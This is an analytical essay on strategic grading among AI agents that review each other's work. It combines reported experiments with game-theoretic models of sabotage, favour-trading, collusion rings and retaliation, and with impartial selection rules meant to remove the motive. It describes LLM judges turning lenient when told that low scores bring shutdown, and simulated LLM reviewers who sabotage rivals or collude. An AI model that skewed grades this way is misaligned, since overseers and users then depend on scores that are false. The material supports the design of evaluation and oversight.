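# Retaliation and strategic grading when AI agents evaluate each other's work

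## Who grades whom, and what counts as strategic grading

In peer grading, the people or systems that produce work also judge the work of others. Students mark each other's homework, researchers referee each other's papers, and some companies have employees rate the colleagues they compete with for promotion. This saves an organisation the cost of outside experts. Its weakness is that every grader's own work is also being graded. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, give the example of a class graded on a curve, where a student can gain by misreporting the quality of a classmate's work.

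AI agents now grade each other too. Most of them run on a language model, an AI system that has learned from text to write and reason and that can act as an agent once it has tools. A language-model judge is a language model used to grade answers. A program sends it the task, one or more answers and a scoring guide, and the model returns a score or names the better answer, often with a line of justification. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models from nine companies grade each other. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored the answers from 1 to 10. The guide put correctness first, with 7 to 9 for mostly correct answers, 4 to 6 for partly correct ones, and 1 to 3 for answers that were mostly wrong or unsupported. Excluding self-scores, the run produced 55,440 grades, and the study ranked each model by the average grade from its eleven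 peers.

Even when self-scores are dropped, a model still has a stake in the scores it gives, because its rank also depends on its rivals' averages. Margalit and colleagues point out that the model helps set those averages. Strategic grading means giving a score that differs from one's honest opinion because of the effect the score will have.

### Where AI agents do this today

The simplest arrangement is a panel. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released LLM Council, a small program that puts a user's question to several models. It then asks them to "review and rank each other's work", as Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes him, and a chairman model writes the reply. VentureBeat reported that the default panel had one model each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and that each saw the others' answers without names. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in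 the Frontier Program* describes a one-way version called Critique, in which Anthropic's Claude reviews a draft by OpenAI's GPT before the user sees it. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026), Critique would be the default when users let the software choose the model.

Scores have more effect on the models when they are used for training. In each match in *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (2025), two models answer the same instruction and all the other models in the pool score both answers. Scores from judges with higher reputations count more, and the resulting preferences become training data for every model in the pool. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) keeps the same peer scoring and updates the reputations after each match. Models never judge their own matches, but they can judge one match and compete in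 the next.

AI agents evaluate each other's work most often in code review. GitHub reported in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026) that its assistant, Copilot, performs more than one in five code reviews on the site. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, traced 2.83 million pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) to AI agents and found that 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, had at least one AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Some products reviewed each other's code. Copilot reviewed code from OpenAI's Codex 18,114 times, and Codex reviewed Copilot's 4,772 times. People may also have looked at many of these changes, though *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents were the only reviewers for 58.77% of the agent-written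 pull requests in popular repositories that received any review.

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who wins, so criticizing the other side is part of the task. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), for instance, measures a debater by how often the judge picks its answer.

Automated research borrows from all of these. Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), uses one agent to review hypotheses and another to rank them in a tournament of simulated debates, using the Elo rating system from chess. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) objects that such a tournament amplifies whatever the underlying judge rewards, so a biased judge produces a confident but wrong research agenda. Other designs separate the referee from the agents whose work is reviewed. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and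 Bernal Neira (2026) had a fresh agent review every result their swarms produced. The referees in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) work alone, with a budget of $3.50 and 60 steps, and are told that the burden of proof lies on the conjecture.

### Error, bias and strategy

Suppose a piece of work has true quality *q*, the grader's honest opinion is *h*, and the grader submits the score *s*. Grading can go wrong because *h* differs from *q* or because *s* differs from *h*.

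Honest error occurs when *h* differs from *q* without any pattern and the grader reports *h*. Such error is common. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had one model judge the same 500 pairs of answers twice, with identical instructions and the setting meant to minimise randomness. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the questions.

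Bias is systematic error. A judge may favour long answers, the first answer on the page, or text that resembles its own (self-preference). A biased grader still reports its actual assessment, so *s* equals *h*. The two differ only in strategic grading, and the difference must come from the consequences of the score.

For people, *h* is what they would say in private. It is less clear that a language model has a private opinion, so the most workable definition of *h* is the score the same model gives the same work when the score has no consequences. Under this definition, calling grading "strategic" doesn't imply that the model has a plan or an inner life. A habit rewarded in training would count, provided it responds to the score's consequences.

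Nobody outside sees *h*, and a careful cheat can keep *s* within the range of honest disagreement, so a single score in that range can't prove that the grader cheated. *CABAL* (2026) simulates reviewers who conspire at a conference. In its "subtle" version, each conspirator must give an ally's paper the highest score that a fair expert could plausibly give, and must not mention the arrangement.

### Four agents

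Agents A, B, C and D each submit a piece of work, with true qualities 8, 7, 6 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Each agent grades the other three, and the agent with the highest mean grade wins. If everyone is honest and accurate, the means are 8, 7, 6 and 5.

Now B gives A a 4. A's mean falls to (4 + 8 + 8)/3 = 6.67, and B wins with its 7. This is *sabotage*: scoring a competitor below one's honest opinion to improve one's own standing or an ally's. If B had given A a 5, they would have tied. A grade that is off by *d* moves a mean over *k* graders by *d/k*, so with nine graders the same 4 would have left A in first place at 7.56. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), simulated reviewers commit sabotage by scoring a fixed two levels below their honest score on a conference's scale, which turns an 8 into a 5.

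B could also have marked down everyone. Stelmakh and colleagues note that when mean scores decide the ranking, a grader who cares only about rank does best to give every rival the lowest possible grade, regardless of the quality of the grader's own work. If all four agents did this, every mean would be 1 and the ranking would contain no information.

If C and D instead give each other 10 in the honest round, C's mean rises to (6 + 6 + 10)/3 = 7.33, and C takes second place from B. Both tens are *inflation*, which is any score above the grader's honest opinion, whatever the reason. If D gave its 10 in return for a better score, or in hope of one, the reason was *reciprocity*. *Collusion* is coordination between graders, by agreement or by learned habit, that helps them at the expense of accurate scores. A group whose members favour each other's work is a *ring*. Reciprocity and collusion overlap,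 because a favour that C and D return often enough becomes a learned habit of this kind. D's mean rises to 6.67 but D still comes last, so the exchange makes sense for D only if it values the score itself or expects something later.

In the round after B's sabotage, A gives B a 1. B's mean falls to (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5, which ties D for last place. *Retaliation* is harming someone, by a low score or otherwise, in return for a bad score or a rejection. It responds to a past act, while sabotage aims at a future result, and one low grade can do both. If B has gone back to honest grading, A would lead by 8 to 7 even after grading B honestly, so the 1 wins A no place and is purely retaliation. If B gives A another 4, A has to lower B's mean to win, but a 5 would be enough, because it puts B at 6.33 against A's 6.67. Dropping the grade further, from 5 to 1, gains A no place in that round.

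| Round | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone honest | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| B gives A a 4 | 6.67 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| C and D give each other 10 | 8 | 7 | 7.33 | 6.67 |
| A gives B a 1, the rest honest | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Every row of this table also has an innocent explanation that would produce the same mean grades. B may have misread A's work, C and D may share a taste that A and B lack, and A may dislike the way B writes in every round.

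### The test

The test is therefore an experiment that holds the work fixed, changes only the stake, the identity or the history, and checks whether the score changes. The stake is what the grader or the graded party gains or loses through the score. Identity is who the grader believes wrote the work. History is what the two have previously done to each other. To test A's 1, we would compare it with the grade A gives the identical work when some other agent handed out the 4.

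Records of ordinary grading rarely show whether a grade was strategic. Li, Louis and colleagues (2024), in *Reciprocity in Peer Assessments*, list the obstacles for human graders. There is usually no objective measure to compare with the score, a generous grade may come from kindness toward a colleague, and people who deal with each other for years develop norms of leniency that look just like calculated favours.

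Because AI judges are noisy, the experimenter has to repeat each condition and use the same judge throughout. Yorke's judge changed a fifth of its verdicts without cause. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a replacement model can rank the same pieces of work in a different order, so no uniform correction can restore the old scores.

Grading counts as strategic only if the scores change with the stakes and change in the direction that serves the grader's interest. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models rate the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, changing only one sentence of the instructions. One version warned that low scores would lead to retraining of the model under evaluation, and another that they would lead to its permanent shutdown. A third said that high scores would release it to millions of users, which ought to make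 a judge that weighs consequences stricter. The judges mostly became more lenient under all three. The largest shift came under the third, where the share of subtly harmful answers that one judge flagged as unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Greater leniency makes no strategic sense there, and Gupta and colleagues suspect a trained habit of avoiding conflict. The judge's reasoning does little to explain the change, since a keyword search of that judge's 4,560 written explanations found no mention of the consequences.

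A change in score when only the author's stated identity changes is even weaker evidence of strategic grading. If a judge takes half a point off an answer on learning that a rival wrote it, it may be marking down a competitor. It may equally have picked up a low opinion of that rival from its training text, in which case the name has changed *h* and the judge is reporting it faithfully. When Margalit and colleagues revealed the models' names, some models' scores rose and others' fell, although the judges were, in their words, "prompted evaluators rather than strategic optimizers". Varying both the name and the stake can separate the two explanations. If the rival loses the same half point whether or not the judge is competing with it, the
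loss is bias, but if the loss appears only under competition, it may be strategic.

In Li and colleagues' simulated conference, language-model reviewers who belonged to a ring and aimed for its joint success marked outsiders down more often than other reviewers did. When the experimenters told ring members to count only their own papers' success, the difference shrank but did not disappear, so belonging to the group had an effect beyond the payoff.

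When nobody can vary the stake, Stelmakh and colleagues offer a statistical test instead. If work is assigned to graders at random, an honest grader's ranking of other people's work should be independent of the work that the grader submitted. A prejudiced grader is hard on the same group regardless of their own submission, whereas a strategic grader picks targets according to where their own work stands. The test needs rankings because under mean scores the best strategy is to give everyone else the lowest grade, whatever the grader submitted, so the test can't detect it. It also assumes that a grader's honest taste is unrelated to their own work. Self-preference violates that assumption, so the test is risky for language-model judges.

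### Four conditions

Four conditions recur in the evidence on strategic grading. In the example, B's sabotage requires only the first, while A's retaliation requires all four.

- There is a stake. The score decides a place in a ranking, the acceptance of a paper, a judge's future weight or what a model learns next.
- The graders are identifiable, so that an agent can tell who gave it which score. Removing names helps, but Margalit and colleagues caution that style may still allow a judge to recognise its own output.
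- The same agents meet repeatedly, as Copilot and Codex do on GitHub. A fresh agent for every review rules this out.
- Memory or training carries the past forward. Copilot's reviewer can keep memory across reviews, a feature that GitHub presents as a way to reuse what it has learned about a code base. In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* the carrier is training: the judges' scores change the models themselves, and a model could act on past grades without any record of them.

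## Theory: why a grader would trade favours, punish or mark rivals down

Giving a false score usually has a downside for the grader, whether effort, the risk of a penalty or the discomfort of lying. Economic models of contests and repeated games describe when the gain outweighs that downside. These conditions differ for sabotage, reciprocity and retaliation, and a measure that weakens one can strengthen another.

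### Sabotage mostly helps other people

In the four-agent example, B took first place by giving A a 4. If C had given A that 4 instead, B would still have won, but C would have taken the risk.

*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) describes sabotage as a public good for the remaining contestants. Damaging one rival's result improves a contestant's chances against only that rival, whereas improving their own work helps them against every rival. Sabotage therefore becomes less attractive as the number of contestants grows. An earlier survey with the same title (Amegashie, 2013) notes that in some models it disappears once there are enough contestants.

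The dilution is easy to calculate for a conference that accepts a fixed number of papers. As Li and colleagues point out in *When Reviews Gate Access*, a low score that pushes a paper below the cutoff frees one place, and the saboteur can't choose who gets it. If *n* rejected papers are equally likely to move up and the saboteur wrote one of them, the expected gain is 1/*n* of an acceptance. (For a ring whose members count each other's acceptances, the gain grows with the ring's size.)

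Suppose the conference accepts 27 papers out of 100, so that sinking a rival's paper gains the reviewer 1/73 of an acceptance, or about 0.014. In Li and colleagues' simulation, each dishonest review has a 1% chance of an audit, after which the reviewer can't submit for two rounds. Someone who gets a paper accepted every fourth round would lose half an acceptance to the ban, so the expected penalty is 0.005. Sabotage then benefits the reviewer only if the low score has more than about a one-in-three chance of sinking the rival's paper. With 10 rejected papers instead of 73, the threshold would be one in 20.

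A low score can also hurt a rival beyond the current round. In one version of the simulation, authors with better past scores could submit more papers. The simulated reviewers, whose only goal was to maximise their own expected acceptances, sabotaged 61% of the time in that version, compared with 10% when the submission limit was fixed.

Averaging also weakens sabotage. With nine graders instead of three, A would have stayed in first place even if B had given it a 1. But if A had led by only half a point, B could still have won by grading A five points lower. Sabotage is therefore a greater risk in close contests. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite studies of football and horse racing that found less foul play between unevenly matched opponents.

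The best target depends on how many contestants win a prize. If there is one winner, it makes sense to attack the strongest rival, and Chowdhury and Gürtler warn that talented contestants may therefore stay away or hide their ability. If everyone except the last contestant gets a prize, the best target is the weakest rival. That would apply to a pool of models that drops its worst performer after each round.

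However, I would not rely on dilution to protect a large panel of peer graders. The public-good argument rests on the assumption that a saboteur attacks one rival at a time, with some effort. A grader who scores everyone can mark everyone down with no extra work, and then no other rival benefits. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention an experiment in which sabotage hit all opponents at once, and the number of contestants made no difference.

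Graders who must rank works cannot mark every rival down, because moving one down moves another up. Stelmakh and colleagues analysed a case where five people each rank three works and only one person cheats. No fixed way of reordering the three works beat honesty for every position the cheat's own work could hold. To gain by cheating in such a system, a grader needs at least a rough idea of where their own work stands.

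### Reciprocity and the first mover

Giving someone else a high score doesn't by itself raise the grader's own. In *Reciprocity in Peer Assessments*, Li and colleagues explain favours with a model adapted from Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998). In the model, people care about what others receive, and they care more about those who seem kind. Each grader has a coefficient *a*, known only to that grader, which is positive for altruism and negative for spite.

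Suppose grader 1 thinks grader 2's work deserves *h*, gives it the score *s*, and receives the score *r* from grader 2. Grader 1's utility is

−(*h* − *s*)² + (*a*₁ + *a*₂)*s* + *r*.

The first term is the cost of lying, the second is the pleasure or displeasure that grader 1 takes in the other's score, and the third is grader 1's own score. If both submit at the same time, *s* cannot influence *r*, and grader 1 has to guess *a*₂. Grader 1 therefore maximises −(*h* − *s*)² + (*a*₁ + E[*a*₂])*s*, where E[*a*₂] is the expected value of *a*₂. The derivative, 2(*h* − *s*) + *a*₁ + E[*a*₂], equals zero when

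*s* = *h* + (*a*₁ + E[*a*₂])/2.

If *a*₁ and E[*a*₂] are both 0.5, grader 1 adds half a point. This inflation comes from kindness, since grader 1 can't expect anything in return for the score.

Now let grader 1 go first, and let grader 2 see the score before replying. Grader 2 doesn't know exactly what their own work deserved, so a high score could mean good work or a kind grader. Grader 2 attributes some of it to kindness and replies more generously. In equilibrium, each extra point from grader 1 raises the expected reply by

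*b* = var(*a*) / (var(*a*) + 4 var(*h*)),

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely kindness and quality vary. The 4 appears because only half of *a*₁ shows up in the score, so that differences in quality hide it more effectively. Grader 1 anticipates the reply, which adds *bs* to the sum to maximise, and gives

*s* = *h* + (*a*₁ + E[*a*₂] + *b*)/2.

With both variances equal to 1, *b* is 1/5 and the first mover adds another tenth of a point. On average the first mover gains nothing from this padding, because grader 2 expects it and corrects for it. But a first mover who left it out would look less kind than they are, so first movers keep adding it.

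The formula also implies that the padding grows when people know the quality of their own work. If grader 2 knew exactly what their work deserved, they would recognise every extra point as a gift, so *b* would rise to 1 and the padding to half a point. If all graders were equally kind, grader 2 could learn nothing about the other grader's kindness from a score, and *b* would be zero.

The same mechanism produces retaliation. With *b* at 1/5, each point grader 1 takes off lowers the expected reply by a fifth of a point, even if the two never meet again. Levine needed this feature to explain how people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. People often reject greedy proposals at their own expense. Levine found that fixed amounts of altruism and spite could not explain both these rejections and the fairly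 modest demands most proposers made.

The model predicts inflated scores in simultaneous grading only if the average of *a* is positive, as Li and colleagues assume. Levine estimated an average of about −0.21, with about 28% of his players altruistic, 52% mildly spiteful and 20% strongly spiteful. If graders resembled those players, simultaneous scores would be too low, although the first mover's padding would remain because it depends on the variance of *a*. Colleagues may well be kinder to each other than anonymous players dividing money. In Li and colleagues' online experiment, average scores were too high and all the results went in the predicted direction, but statistical tests supported only about half of the predictions.

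### When the threat of retaliation keeps scores high

Graders who meet repeatedly can also inflate each other's scores out of self-interest. Suppose two graders mark each other's work in every round. An inflated score raises the receiver's payoff by *g* and lowers the giver's by *c*, with *g* larger than *c*. If both inflate, each gains *g* − *c* per round. A payoff in the next round counts for *d* times as much as one now, where *d* is below 1 because the graders are impatient or may not meet again.

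A grader who is honest for one round saves *c*. With probability *p* the other identifies them and never inflates their score again. They then lose *g* − *c* in every later round, a stream worth *d*(*g* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) today. Staying in the arrangement is better if the saving is no larger than the expected loss:

*c*(1 − *d*) ≤ *d* · *p* · (*g* − *c*).

The threat is credible because neither grader gains by resuming the favours alone once they have stopped. The table shows the smallest *p* that sustains mutual inflation when *g* is 1. The second column gives the expected number of further rounds if *d* is only the chance of meeting again.

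| *d* | Further rounds | Smallest *p* if *c* = 0.3 | Smallest *p* if *c* = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Withdrawing a favour is the mildest punishment. If the injured grader marks the other down enough to lower their payoff by 1 in every later round, the loss per round rises from 0.7 to 1.7 in the *c* = 0.3 column, and the smallest *p* at *d* = 0.5 falls from 0.43 to 0.18. This punishment is less credible because the punisher has to keep lying too. It is more credible if the punisher is spiteful in Levine's sense, or gains rank when the other falls.

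### What anonymity can do

Anonymous scores lower *p*, but how much this helps depends on *d*. Suppose someone receives one honest score among several inflated ones and guesses at random who gave it. With three graders, *p* is 1/3, which is too low to sustain inflation at *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3. At *d* = 0.9, even a random guess among 21 graders would be enough. The inequality ignores the damage that wrong guesses do to loyal partners, so real arrangements would be more fragile. Graders can often do better than a random guess. Li and colleagues remark in *Reciprocity in Peer Assessments* that scholars frequently have a good idea who their anonymous reviewers are.

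Collective punishment works even when graders are anonymous. If the injured party stops inflating everyone's score, the honest grader suffers along with the rest without having to be identified. If there are only two graders, each already knows who graded them.

Anonymity also protects saboteurs. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that, in laboratory experiments, fear of retaliation deters sabotage only if victims can learn who sabotaged them and will meet the saboteur again. They therefore see a case for making sabotage publicly visible, but warn that retaliation can provoke further retaliation and escalate.

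Whether to hide names depends on what the scores decide. When two agents compete only for rank, mutual inflation cancels out and sabotage is the main danger, so visible names are useful. Hiding names is much more useful when many agents need to reach a fixed standard, because a grader then gains little by marking a rival down and a lot by trading favours.

### Strangers who meet once

Large computer-science conferences let reviewers bid for the submissions they want to review. Some reviewers now use public social platforms to find strangers who will trade bids with them. Each bids on the other's paper, and whoever is assigned the other's paper is supposed to give it a high score. Xing and Brian (2026) proved in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* that such a deal is not individually rational in a single round.

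The proof works backward from the last step, the review itself. A reviewer who has received the partner's paper can't affect the review of their own paper, because the partner writes it separately. An inflated review takes effort and risks a penalty, so an honest one is better for the reviewer, however valuable an acceptance would be. Both partners foresee this, so neither uses a bid on the other's paper. Neither then has a reason to tell a stranger, who might report it, which submission is theirs, or to post the offer in the first place.

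This result assumes that the partners are strangers who meet at one conference, learn nothing afterwards about what the other did, and care only about their own payoff. It also assumes that posting, bidding and inflating each have a cost. Since people do post these offers, at least one assumption must fail in practice. Xing and Brian point to repetition and observation, since authors see the reviews of their own papers, deadlines recur every few months, and the groups remember who kept their word. Under repeated play, their condition for a stable partnership is *d* ≥ *c*/*g*, which is the inequality above with *p* = 1. Here *g* and *c* are averages that allow for the chance that a bid fails, and *c* includes the cost of the bid.

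Setting *p* to 1 favours the colluders, because although an honest review of a partner's paper is easy to spot, a partner who never bid looks exactly like one who bid and lost. Colluders can only end the partnership after several rounds in which the partner fails to get their paper. They risk dropping loyal partners if they end it too soon and rewarding cheats if they wait too long. In Xing and Brian's simulation of a conference without defences, a limit of three to five rounds kept wrongful break-ups rare and still deterred cheats. No limit worked when the conference randomised reviewer assignment, because colluders had to wait at least seven rounds to keep wrongful break-ups rare and at most five to deter cheats.

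Collusion is easier when reviews take less time to write. A favourable review has to convince the other reviewers, and writing one by hand takes hours. In a simulated population, the share of reviewers who could sustain a partnership rose from 68% with handwritten reviews to 92% with machine assistance. The percentages depend on values that Xing and Brian had to assume, but the increase follows from a lower *c*.

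### Agents without memory

For a language model, a flattering review takes no more effort than an honest one. If inflating grades also carries no penalty, *c* is zero and the one-round proof no longer holds, because a selfish grader is indifferent between honesty and inflation. Even a slight inclination to please the other side would then lead the grader to inflate.

The repeated-grading inequality is harder to apply. An agent without memory has no future payoffs to protect within a single call, so *d* is effectively zero even if everyone can see who gave which score. Code review on GitHub comes close to this when the reviewer keeps no memory. The products are identifiable, but a call that reviews one change doesn't benefit from how the other product treats the next change.

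Past events can still affect such an agent through its context (the text the model receives with the task), stored records such as a judge's reputation, or training.

None of this automatically gives the agent a reason to care about later rounds. An agent can retaliate if its context includes the line "Agent B gave you a 4", but the threat of retaliation deters only a grader that takes later rounds into account. Memoryless agents could therefore retaliate without the threat deterring any of them. The language-model reviewers in *When Reviews Gate Access* made each decision in an independent call, and the experimenters supplied the rules, the payoffs and the agent's own forecasts in the prompt.

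Training could teach a model to return favours even if the model does not consider later rounds in any single call. If training rewards the model for the total score it receives over a long series of mutual gradings, returning favours raises that total, so training can strengthen the habit. The relevant *d* is then the weight that the training reward gives to later rounds. If training instead rewards each grade for its accuracy, returning favours does not increase the reward.

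Levine's mechanism would also work differently among copies of one model. If the copies knew that they shared the same *a*, a generous score would reveal nothing about its giver, and the first mover would have no reason to pad the score it gave. The copies might still inflate each other's scores out of self-preference, or because they had been trained to cooperate.

### What the models leave open

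The inequality shows when mutual inflation can last, but not whether it will start, because honest grading by everyone is also stable at every value of *d* and *p*. Levine's model has the same problem in a single round. His fitted values are consistent with most players making different demands depending on how kind they are, as they did in the data, but equally consistent with everyone demanding $7 or everyone demanding $8.

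Most of the inputs are also unknown. Xing and Brian could take submission numbers and acceptance rates from public statistics, but they had no data on how much an inflated review is worth to its recipient or how heavily colluders discount the future. For AI agents, even the sign of *a* is unknown.

All of these models also assume that graders respond sensibly to their incentives. The judges that Gupta and colleagues tested became more lenient even where leniency made no strategic sense. An experimenter could mistake such a judge for an altruist with a positive *a*, unless the experiment also varied what the other grader had done.

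## Theory: grading rules that remove the motive, and where they fail

The models so far take the grading rule as given and identify when a grader gains from a false score. An organiser can also choose an *impartial* rule, under which nothing graders report can change their own chance of winning. Leaving out self-scores isn't enough to make a rule impartial, as B's score of 4 for A showed in the four-agent example.

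Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, studied a simple case in which each member of a group nominates one colleague. They assume that people's only selfish concern is whether they win, and that they also have a disinterested opinion about who else deserves the prize. In an ordinary vote, wanting to win can distort people's nominations, but an impartial rule lets them report their opinion of others without hurting their own chances.

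### Rules without chance

An impartial rule that can't use chance may pick winners with far fewer nominations than the most-nominated agents. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies rules that pick exactly *k* winners from *n* agents, each of whom can nominate as many others as it likes. It proves that for every *k* from 1 to *n* − 1, no deterministic impartial rule can guarantee its winners any fixed fraction, however small, of the total nominations held by the *k* most-nominated agents.

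To prove this for one prize, suppose agents 1 and 2 nominate each other and nobody else nominates anyone. If a third agent wins, the rule has already failed, because that agent has no nominations. So suppose agent 1 wins, and agent 2 then withdraws its nomination. Agent 2's own report can't change its result, so it must lose again. But it now has the only nomination, so the winner has none.

The problem remains even when almost everyone wins, as in a pool of models that drops one member per round. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, compete for two places. When nobody nominates anyone, the rule must still leave one agent out, which we can call C. If C always abstains, and A and B can each either nominate C or abstain, there are four possible sets of ballots. In three of them C is the only agent with a nomination, so a rule with any guarantee must give C a place in all three.

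A's place can't depend on A's own vote. The four cases form two pairs that differ only in A's vote, so A wins a place in both cases of a pair or in neither, which means A wins in an even number of cases. The same is true of B, and C wins in three cases, so the total number of places is odd. But filling two places in each of four cases takes eight, so no such rule exists. The same counting argument works for any number of agents and places.

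Alon and colleagues' proof works only if agents can abstain. Holzman and Moulin found two limits even when everyone must nominate exactly one person.

- If a rule counts ballots without regard to who cast them, it can be impartial only by giving the prize to the same person every time. An impartial rule has to ignore A's ballot when it decides about A, and if it can't tell A's ballot from B's, it has to ignore B's too.
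- No impartial rule can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a unanimous favourite wins. This also holds for lotteries. If a lottery treats everyone alike and never picks an agent without nominations, a unanimous favourite among four agents wins with probability exactly 3/4.

An organiser can hide from A who graded A's work, but the limit on unsigned ballots means the organiser's own rule must use that information.

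### What chance recovers

Alon and colleagues also found that random grouping recovers much of the loss. Their method randomly splits the agents into groups and picks the members of each group with the most nominations from other groups. With two groups, the winners have on average at least a quarter as many nominations as the *k* most-nominated agents, for any *k*. With about *k*^(1/3) groups, the guaranteed share approaches 1 as *k* grows.

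*Optimal Impartial Selection*, by Fischer and Klimm, raised the guarantee for a single prize from a quarter to a half. Their rule considers the agents in random order and keeps one provisional winner. Each new agent replaces the provisional winner if it has more nominations from the agents already considered, not counting any nomination by the provisional winner. An agent's nominations therefore count only once that agent can no longer win.

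A half is the best possible. If two agents nominate each other and the rule treats them alike, each wins with probability at most 1/2. If one of them withdraws its nomination, it becomes the only nominee, but its own chance of winning can't rise, so it is still at most 1/2.

The table gives the best guarantees and the ceilings for impartial rules, as shares of the maximum number of nominations. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) is the source of the figures for single nominations. The single-nomination ceiling applies to rules that must work for groups of every size, but a rule for large groups might get close to 3/4.

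| Setting | Best guarantee | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly *k* winners, no chance | 0 | 0 |
| One or two winners, no chance | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One winner, lottery | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One winner, lottery, exactly one nomination each | 0.669 | 76/105 ≈ 0.724 |
| *k* winners, lottery | approaches 1 as *k* grows | 1 − 1/(*k*² + *k*) |

The second row shows how much an organiser gains by letting the number of winners vary. Olckers and Walsh call this flexibility crucial in their survey of manipulation in peer mechanisms.

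*Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) shows that these rules can do better with a prediction of who will receive the most nominations, which could come from a language model that isn't taking part. When each agent nominates one other, the rule puts the predicted winner last in the random order, so that almost every nomination for it counts. If the prediction is right, the rule achieves the maximum number of nominations, and if it is wrong, the rule still guarantees half that number. The trade-off is harsher when agents can nominate any number of others. A rule that then guarantees 0.8 of the maximum for correct predictions can guarantee at most 0.2 for wrong ones. One of the paper's motivating cases is a proposal that AI systems vote to destroy those among them that seem misaligned. Cembrano and colleagues consider it naive to expect honest votes if a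 vote can affect the voter's own survival.

### Six agents in two groups

The partition rule also works with grades, as long as every work has the same number of graders. In this example, agents A, B, C and D from before have qualities 8, 7, 6 and 5, and two new agents, E and F, have qualities 4 and 3. The organiser has two prizes.

1. Before the grading, the organiser draws two groups of three at random. Suppose Red consists of A, D and E, and Blue of B, C and F.
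2. Each agent grades the three agents in the other group.
3. The organiser averages the three grades for each work.
4. The best agent in each group wins one prize. This quota of one per group is fixed in advance.

If everyone is honest, A wins Red with a mean of 8 and B wins Blue with a mean of 7.

C wants B's prize, but it can't mark B down because it grades only Red. B's and C's mean grades both come entirely from A, D and E. C's grades for those three affect only who wins Red's prize, and Red gets exactly one prize whatever C does. The same argument holds for each of the six agents, whatever grades the others give. It depends on the fixed quota, because if the group with the higher total got both prizes, C could help itself by marking Red down.

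Now suppose C and D make a deal. D gives C a 10, which raises C's mean to (6 + 6 + 10)/3 = 7.33, above B's 7. C gives D a 10 and A a 3, which raises D's mean to 6.67 and lowers A's to (8 + 8 + 3)/3 = 6.33.

| | A (Red) | D (Red) | E (Red) | B (Blue) | C (Blue) | F (Blue) | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone honest | 8 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | A and B |
| C and D trade | 6.33 | 6.67 | 4 | 7 | 7.33 | 3 | C and D |

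C and D each gain nothing from their own false grades, but each wins a prize because of the other's. Sabotage has also returned, since C's grade of 3 for A helps D. The rule prevents agents from sabotaging others for their own gain, but it doesn't prevent collusion.

Having agents grade only the other group can even make collusion easier. In an ordinary ranking, giving a rival a 10 may lower the grader's own place, and that loss is part of the cost *c* in the repeated-grading inequality. Under this rule, the favour doesn't affect the grader's rank. Retaliation is just as easy, because a grader can punish anyone in the other group without risking its own prize.

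Holzman and Moulin assume that agents care only about whether they themselves win. If C and D are copies of the same model, they might favour each other without a deal.

A cleverer rule could prevent such deals only by nearly ignoring merit. Suppose that under some rule no two agents can both gain by misreporting together. When there are no nominations, at least two agents must have a chance of *k*/(*n* − 1) or less, because otherwise the chances would add up to more than *k*. Now suppose these two nominate each other. They can't both gain, so one of them still has at most that chance. If that agent then withdraws its nomination, its chance stays the same, and it is the only nominee. Alon and colleagues conclude that the rule can't guarantee more than *k*/(*n* − 1) of the maximum. With six agents and two prizes, this limit is 2/5, while choosing two agents at random already achieves 1/3.

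Collusion is easy to prevent when the organiser knows which agents might collude, such as models from one company, and can put them in the same group. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) points out that colluders in the same group can't help each other, because they grade only agents outside it.

### What the quota costs

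Random grouping can put too many of the strongest agents in one group. In two draws out of five, A and B end up in the same group and only one of them wins. Aziz and colleagues describe a contest with 18 agents in three groups and six prizes. Everyone agrees on the best six agents, four of whom are in one group and two in another. Fixed quotas still give each group two prizes, including the group with none of the best six.

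Their alternative sets the quotas from the grades. Each agent divides one point among the agents it reviews, all of them outside its own group. A group's quota is its share of all the points, multiplied by *k*. Agents can't raise their own group's quota, because their point goes entirely to other groups however they divide it.

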